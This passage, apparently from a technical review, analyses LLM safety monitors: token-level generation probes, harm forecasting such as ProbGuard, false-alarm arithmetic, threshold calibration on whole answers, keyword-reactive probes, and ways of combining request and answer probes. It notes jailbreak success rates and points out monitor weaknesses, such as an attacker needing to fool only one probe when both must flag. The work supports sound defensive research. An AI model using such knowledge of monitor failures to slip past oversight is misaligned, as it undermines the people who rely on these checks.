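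A detector can also flag an answer too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a rival detector, people marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop answers before that point, which the paper attributes to overreacting to keywords. This seems to conflict with the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, in which the first flag fell inside the sentence that people had marked as unsafe in nearly 86% of cases. However, the two tests use different data and criteria. If the explicit words come late in an unsafe sentence, a flag on its first word counts as correct in the Qwen3Guard test but premature in the NExT-Guard test.

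A monitor that flags a harmful answer early may be predicting the harm, or it may be reacting to a word like "poison" and happen to be right. Only harmless answers that begin the same way can distinguish the two. Li, Sheng and colleagues give an example that looks like prediction. An answer explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for those determined to do it anyway. They report that the monitor responds to the "However", before any of the guide has appeared.

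### Forecasting harm before it appears

Some detectors make such forecasts deliberately. If the forecast is right, the system can stop the answer before any harmful text appears, so it needs no buffer. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk at any point in an answer as the probability that the model would produce an unsafe answer if it continued from there. The beginning of the synthesis route, "To understand this reaction we first need", could lead to a recipe or to a lecture on chemical history, so a probability describes its risk better than a label of safe or unsafe, which would be arbitrary.

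To estimate the risk that an answer will be unsafe, the researchers stop the model after a few tokens and let it finish the answer 16 times, randomly sampling up to 512 more tokens each time. A judge model classifies each finished answer, and the estimated risk is the share it classifies as unsafe. If 12 of the 16 are unsafe, the risk is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.11 in this example. Using 16 samples instead of 128 changed the verdict between safe and unsafe for 3.6% of the answers.

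Sampling 16 continuations for every user would take far too much compute, so the researchers do it only to produce training data. They then train a separate model, ProbGuard, on this data to predict the sampled risk from the request and the protected model's first few output steps. At each step, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities rather than activations, so its input includes likely alternatives as well as the token the model wrote. According to the model card for *ProbGuard 0.6b*, the protected model has to expose these probabilities, which makes the method most practical for the company that runs the model.

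The researchers compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on three models and three sets of prompts, after ten tokens of the answer. The methods included asking the model how confident it was, text guards, streaming monitors and detectors that read activations. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted and the sampled risk, so a prediction of 0.9 where the sampled risk is 0.75 contributes 0.0225. The expected calibration error sorts the predictions into ten bands and compares the average prediction in each with the average sampled risk. Both measure error, and zero is perfect. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the nine combinations of model and prompt set. The last column shows how often six kinds of jailbreak still succeeded against Qwen3-8B, averaged over two sets of harmful requests.

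| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.142 | 0.131 | 9.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0.156 | 0.136 | 4.7% |
| ShieldHead (reads activations) | 0.171 | 0.273 | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 2.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.519 | 0.597 | Not reported |
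| No defence | | | 45.8% |

The abstract claims that ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine combinations. It had the lowest Brier score in each, but in one of them ShieldHead had a slightly lower calibration error (0.094 against 0.099).

The linear probe had a Brier score of 0.519, while predicting 0.5 every time could never score worse than 0.25. The probe was probably detecting harmful requests rather than estimating the risk of a harmful answer, so its scores would be far too high when the model usually refuses. The paper's main text describes training only ProbGuard on the sampled risks, so the comparison mostly shows that ordinary detectors don't output this probability. It provides little evidence about whether activations contain the information needed to estimate it.

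A smaller experiment, on Qwen3-8B and one set of prompts, tests that more fairly by training on the same target with different inputs. Activations gave a Brier score of 0.089 and a calibration error of 0.029. Output probabilities gave 0.014 and 0.025, and the plain text of the answer gave 0.016 and 0.018. A forecaster that gives nearly every answer the average risk would have a low calibration error and a much higher Brier score, so the version trained on activations may have learned little about individual answers. The plain text did almost as well as the probabilities on this model, which suggests that most of ProbGuard's advantage comes from its training target. On Llama 3, the probabilities helped somewhat more.

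The jailbreak results are impressive but incomplete. Huang and colleagues set the thresholds on a validation set, then tested only harmful requests and did not report how many harmless answers the same thresholds would stop. Their training prompts were also all harmful. An operator would want to know what ProbGuard predicts after ten tokens of a harmless answer, such as a chemistry lesson.

One of the three scores in *AERIC* also forecasts harm, but only a few tokens ahead. Forecasting could start earlier, from the request alone. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes on input tokens can give early warning that a model will refuse or be jailbroken, but that longer outputs are harder to predict. A synthesis route is a long output, so it may be hard to forecast this way. Kwon's probe predicted refusal only moderately well, even in a small model.

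An operator who relies on a forecast must also decide whether to stop answers that might have turned out harmless, a choice that a detector of existing harm avoids. If the operator stops every answer whose risk exceeds 0.6, up to four in ten of the answers at that level would have been harmless. The user loses almost nothing when the harmless answer would have been a refusal, as it often would be for the kitchen chemist, but the novelist would lose the scene she asked for.

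## False alarms when every token is checked

A detector that checks every token can stop a harmful answer early, but each check can raise a false alarm. Because a flag ends the answer, a single false alarm cuts off a user who asked for nothing harmful. A request probe that reads only the last token of the prompt makes just one decision per message.

Suppose a generation probe wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It then wrongly stops a harmless answer of n tokens with probability

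1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.00001, the probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000 and stops about 0.5% of harmless answers that are 500 tokens long. An operator who wants to stop no more than 0.1% of these answers needs p to be about 0.000002, or one token in 500,000. Longer answers need an even lower p, because at 0.000002 the probe would still stop about 1% of harmless answers that are 5,000 tokens long.

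### Mistakes that come in runs

Real mistakes are not independent and tend to come in runs. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, and smoothing correlates their scores further, since two adjacent 16-token averages have 15 tokens in common.

Suppose p is still 0.00001, but wrongly flagged tokens come in runs of 20. A 500-token answer still contains 0.005 wrongly flagged tokens on average, but only 0.00025 runs, so the probe stops about 0.025% of harmless answers instead of 0.5%. In the extreme case, where the probe flags either every token of an answer or none, it stops 0.001%. The same error rate per token can therefore produce error rates per answer that differ by a factor of 500.

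Runs of mistakes also make it less effective to wait for more than one flagged token before stopping an answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer after flagging k tokens as harmful, wherever they occur. If mistakes were independent, raising k from 1 to 2 would cut wrongful stops from 0.5% to about 0.001%. But if mistakes come in runs of 20, a second flag nearly always follows the first, so raising k to 2 prevents almost no wrongful stops.

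A stricter rule requires the flagged tokens to be consecutive. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which evaluates token-by-token alarms for language model failures, compared runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, setting the threshold for each so that 5% of healthy answers raised a false alarm. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold, so the probes flagged more tokens. But the first alarm came no earlier, as an alarm can only go off once the run is complete.

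### Setting the threshold on whole answers

The error rate per token is a poor guide to the error rate per answer, so an operator has to set the threshold using whole answers. The operator runs the probe over a large collection of harmless answers, records the highest smoothed score in each, and sorts these peaks. With 10,000 answers and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest peak. Each peak already reflects every chance for a false alarm in that answer, so the operator doesn't need to model how errors on different tokens are correlated.

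*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) uses the same rule to detect AI-generated video from the first part of a file. A running maximum never falls, so if it exceeds the threshold for only 0.1% of harmless answers by the end, the false alarm rate is at most 0.1% wherever the monitor stops. Setting a separate threshold for each position doesn't guarantee this limit, because 0.1% of harmless answers might exceed the threshold at token 100 and a different 0.1% at token 200.

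Ignoring the effect of repeated checks can lead to many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a similar problem in monitors that repeatedly check an automated evaluation system for changes. A test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

The whole-answer method needs a lot of harmless text. Zibakhsh and colleagues set their streaming thresholds on 1,703 safe answers, so their 1% threshold depends on the 17 that scored highest. A 0.1% threshold would depend on one or two. The calibration answers must also resemble live traffic in length and subject, because a threshold set on short answers will be too low for long ones.

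A sequential test avoids the dependence on length. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises one by Sadhuka and colleagues that distinguishes successful from unsuccessful runs of a language model. Applied to harm, it would compute after each token

M(t) = P(scores so far, if harmful) / P(scores so far, if harmless)

and flag the answer when M(t) reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. A result called Ville's inequality guarantees that a harmless answer ever reaches this level with probability at most α, however long it runs. For a rate of 0.1%, the scores must be 1,000 times as likely under harm. Ten independent scores, each twice as likely under harm, would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Scores from neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the monitor has to estimate the probability of the whole sequence, and the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

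### How many flags are right

When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong even with a well-set threshold. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

The table shows the share of correct flags for other assumptions, always with 90% detection.

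| Harmful exchanges | False-positive rate 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 64% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8% |

Catching more harm barely improves these figures. In the middle case, perfect detection would raise the share of flags that are correct from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 26%.

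Far more false alarms are acceptable when a probe only escalates exchanges to a second classifier, which decides what to block. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million are harmful, at least 99.8% of the escalations are unnecessary, but each one only uses some extra computation. The false-positive rate that matters to users is the whole system's, and the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

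A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate on one topic. If biology questions make up 0.5% of traffic, and a detector wrongly flags a tenth of them and nothing else, its overall false-positive rate is 0.05%. A biology student might still run into false alarms every day, though most users would never see one.

There is some evidence that probes err in this direction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate text classifiers did, although they had set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. So detectors that refuse ordinary conversations at the same rate can still differ in how often they flag harmless science. They don't report the size of the difference.

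### Probes that react to alarming words

A team including He, Cunningham and Wei tried to reduce these false alarms. In one of their examples, a science-fiction writer asks for believable names for invented diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss flagged the request because of that word. The training data for such probes already included a lot of harmless biology, so the researchers blamed the training objective.

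The softmax-weighted loss gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring windows. One high score on the name of a pathogen is then enough to make the loss small on a harmful exchange, and the probe gains little by learning to recognise anything else in it. The new method averages the K highest window scores instead:

z(exchange) = (1/K) × Σ z̄(t), summed over the K highest-scoring windows

where z̄(t) is the average score over the 16 tokens that end at token t, as before. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy between the exchange's label and sigmoid(z(exchange)). The researchers set K to 8. Raising it from 4 to 8 helped, and raising it to 16 hurt, which they attribute to weak evidence diluting the average.

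The second part is a variance penalty, which is large when a few windows score much higher than the others:

p(t) = sigmoid(z̄(t)/2)

μ = Σ p(t) × z̄(t) / Σ p(t)

penalty = Σ p(t) × (z̄(t) − μ)² / Σ p(t)

The weights p(t) make high-scoring windows count more. Training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and adds it to the loss for harmless exchanges only. Evidence in a harmful exchange may appear in several separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration, and penalising the variance of harmful exchanges tended to reduce detection.

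The objectives give different results for the four smoothed scores from the earlier softmax weighting example, −4, −4, −2 and 3. With K = 2, the two highest scores average 0.5.

| Label of the exchange | Softmax-weighted loss | Top-2 loss | Added variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.07 | 0.47 | None |
| Harmless | 3.02 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, the single high score is enough to make the softmax-weighted loss low, while the new loss still trains the probe to find more evidence. If the exchange is harmless, the new loss penalizes that score less, and the variance penalty makes up only a little of the difference. In this example, the benefit would have to come mainly from what the probe learns from harmful exchanges.

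The researchers say that the new objective requires several windows to support a verdict, but a single extreme token can meet that requirement. Because the windows overlap, the token raises 16 consecutive window scores and can fill all eight places. The case for the method therefore has to rest on its results.

### What the new objective gained

He and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran two biology tests. The first used 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations and about 7,000 recorded attacks, and the second used an in-house collection of biology conversations, only some of which broke the rules. The chemistry test used 895 harmful exchanges and 3,127 harmless texts, including exam questions and ordinary chats about chemistry.

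The table gives log-space AUROC, which is the average true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used this measure. The best possible score is 100.

| Training objective | Biology: Llama | Biology: Qwen | Biology: Gemma | Chemistry: Llama | Chemistry: Qwen | Chemistry: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
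| Softmax-weighted, with variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top 8 windows, with variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Averaging the top windows accounts for most of the gain, which is mostly in biology. In chemistry the gain was two or three points, about the size of the variation between training runs on Llama. Chemistry results improved more, by 7 to 12 points, when the probe read only each layer's MLP term instead of the full activation.

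The biology figures are averages over the two test sets, so the result on each can be worked out. On Qwen3-8B, the softmax-weighted probe scored 86.7 on attacks against WildChat, which implies about 35 on the biology conversations. The new probe scored 94.1 and 66.9 respectively. It improved more on the biology conversations, where the harmless text resembled the harmful text, as expected from a method that reduces reliance on alarming words.

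The paper's main result is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate over strong streaming baselines at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is evidently a gain in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported beside it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 on Llama. If a baseline caught 50% of harmful exchanges, the new method would therefore catch about 86%. The absolute rates appear only in a graph, but the baseline can't have caught more than about 64%, or the new method would exceed 100%. The false-positive rate was measured on the paper's test sets, not on ordinary traffic.

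The new probe's gain was smaller on the most direct test of the keyword problem. The researchers took 64 terms, such as the names of dangerous agents, and had a language model write innocent prompts containing them, like crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions. A second model removed anything remotely suspicious, which left 448 prompts. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests, as did a fine-tuned text classifier. The new probe beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen.

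The probe still makes mistakes on long professional conversations full of technical terms. The variance penalty can't help much there, because a harmless exchange that scores 3 at every position has no variance. He and colleagues suggest that a detector would need to take the purpose of the whole conversation into account. The probe also raised false alarms on players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These conversations discuss infecting people over many sentences, and a detector would have to recognize that they concern a game to classify them as harmless.

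Smoothing involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. In tests, detection became steadily worse as the weight of each new token in the running average rose from 0.1 to 0.7, but higher weights react faster to a synthesis route and so need a shorter buffer.

### False alarms on the request

Request probes make similar mistakes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Marios Tsatsos studied whether a probe trained on one model still works on models derived from it, and measured how often such probes flag harmless requests.

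Tsatsos trained probes on four models, using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of these come in pairs that share an alarming word, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes averaged one layer's activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos then tested them on 2,474 new prompts. The toxic prompts and the harmless ones that sound dangerous came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, and the ordinary instructions came from Alpaca. The first three columns of figures use the default probability threshold of 0.5.

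| Model | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | Toxic prompts flagged at a threshold set on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

For the last column, Tsatsos chose the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because these received lower scores overall. An operator who had tested the filter only on XSTest would have expected it to catch 90%.

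A threshold can also fail when the model changes. When the probes were applied unchanged to versions of the models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they ranked XSTest prompts about as well as before, with AUROC changing by at most 0.011. But their false alarms rose sharply, to between 38% and 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts.

The probes were partly responding to wording. On XSTest, they reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, well above the 0.73 of a classifier that used only the prompt's characters. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64.

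### Comparing the two sides

The 0% to 3% on ordinary instructions in this study is a fairer comparison with the 0.1% of WildChat that Anthropic's probe may refuse than the 29% to 42% on OR-Bench. OR-Bench's harmless prompts are meant to provoke false alarms, the probes had only 450 training examples, and nobody tuned their thresholds. Kwon's request probe flagged 12% of the harmless questions in XSTest, so the rate varies a great deal with the probe and the prompts. Even the rates on ordinary instructions are mostly too high for automatic blocking, and they come from only 500 prompts, too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

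A request probe can also raise a false alarm at any token if it takes the peak of a running average over the prompt, and prompts are often longer than answers. Each new prompt includes the earlier turns, and the activations on those turns don't change. If one harmless passage pushes the peak over the threshold, the probe will therefore block every later message until the user starts a new conversation.

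One way to compare detectors fairly is to give them the same false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared request probes with the model's own refusals this way, counting the refusal of a harmless request as a false alarm. They gave 15 open models harmful and harmless requests altered with rewording, persuasion and jailbreak wrappers. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

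Probes on the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals, identified by searching for refusal phrases, caught 32%. But those probes largely followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of their advantage came from refusals in unusual words that the search had missed. Probes on the last token of the user's words were mostly independent of that decision, but caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. These results weaken the case for using a request probe to catch disguised requests that the model fails to refuse.

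Mishra and colleagues did not read the answer, and none of the other studies compares a request probe with a generation probe at the same false-positive rate on the same traffic. Zibakhsh and colleagues come closest, with results for both prompts and answers. In their study, SingProbe had an average F1 of 83.0 on nine sets of prompts and 77.6 on eight sets of answers, and the two other detectors also scored four or five points higher on prompts. But the benchmarks differ, and F1 depends on how many harmful examples each one contains. The study controls the false-alarm rate only for answers, so it can't show which placement would stop fewer harmless users while catching the same amount of harm.

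### When both probes run

If the system blocks an exchange whenever either probe flags it, the total false-positive rate is

f(total) = f(request) + f(answer) − f(both)

where f(both) is the share of harmless exchanges that both probes flag. If each probe flags 0.05%, the total lies between 0.05%, when they flag the same exchanges, and 0.1%, when they never do. Two probes on one model probably overlap a good deal, since a question about anthrax vaccines may raise the score of both. An operator who can't measure the overlap has to assume the higher total and give each probe a stricter threshold.

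Adding a second probe can reduce detection when the total false-positive rate is fixed, because each probe then needs a stricter threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generation probe alone catches 70% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the operator splits that allowance equally between a request probe and the generation probe, they catch 52% and 63% respectively. Together they catch 82% if their misses are independent. If the request probe adds only 3 percentage points to the generation probe's 63%, they catch 66%, less than the 70% the generation probe caught alone.

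Blocking only when both probes flag an exchange keeps the total false-positive rate no higher than the lower of the two probes' rates, but an attacker then has to fool only one probe. The story about the dying chemist could get through because its request looks harmless, even if the answer plainly describes a synthesis route.

A third option is to add a fraction of the request's score to the answer's running score and flag the exchange when the sum crosses a threshold. An answer would then need less evidence of harm to be flagged if it followed a suspicious request than if it followed an innocent one. The operator could set the threshold using the highest sum reached in each of a set of harmless exchanges, so the measured false alarm rate would already account for the overlap between the two probes' mistakes.
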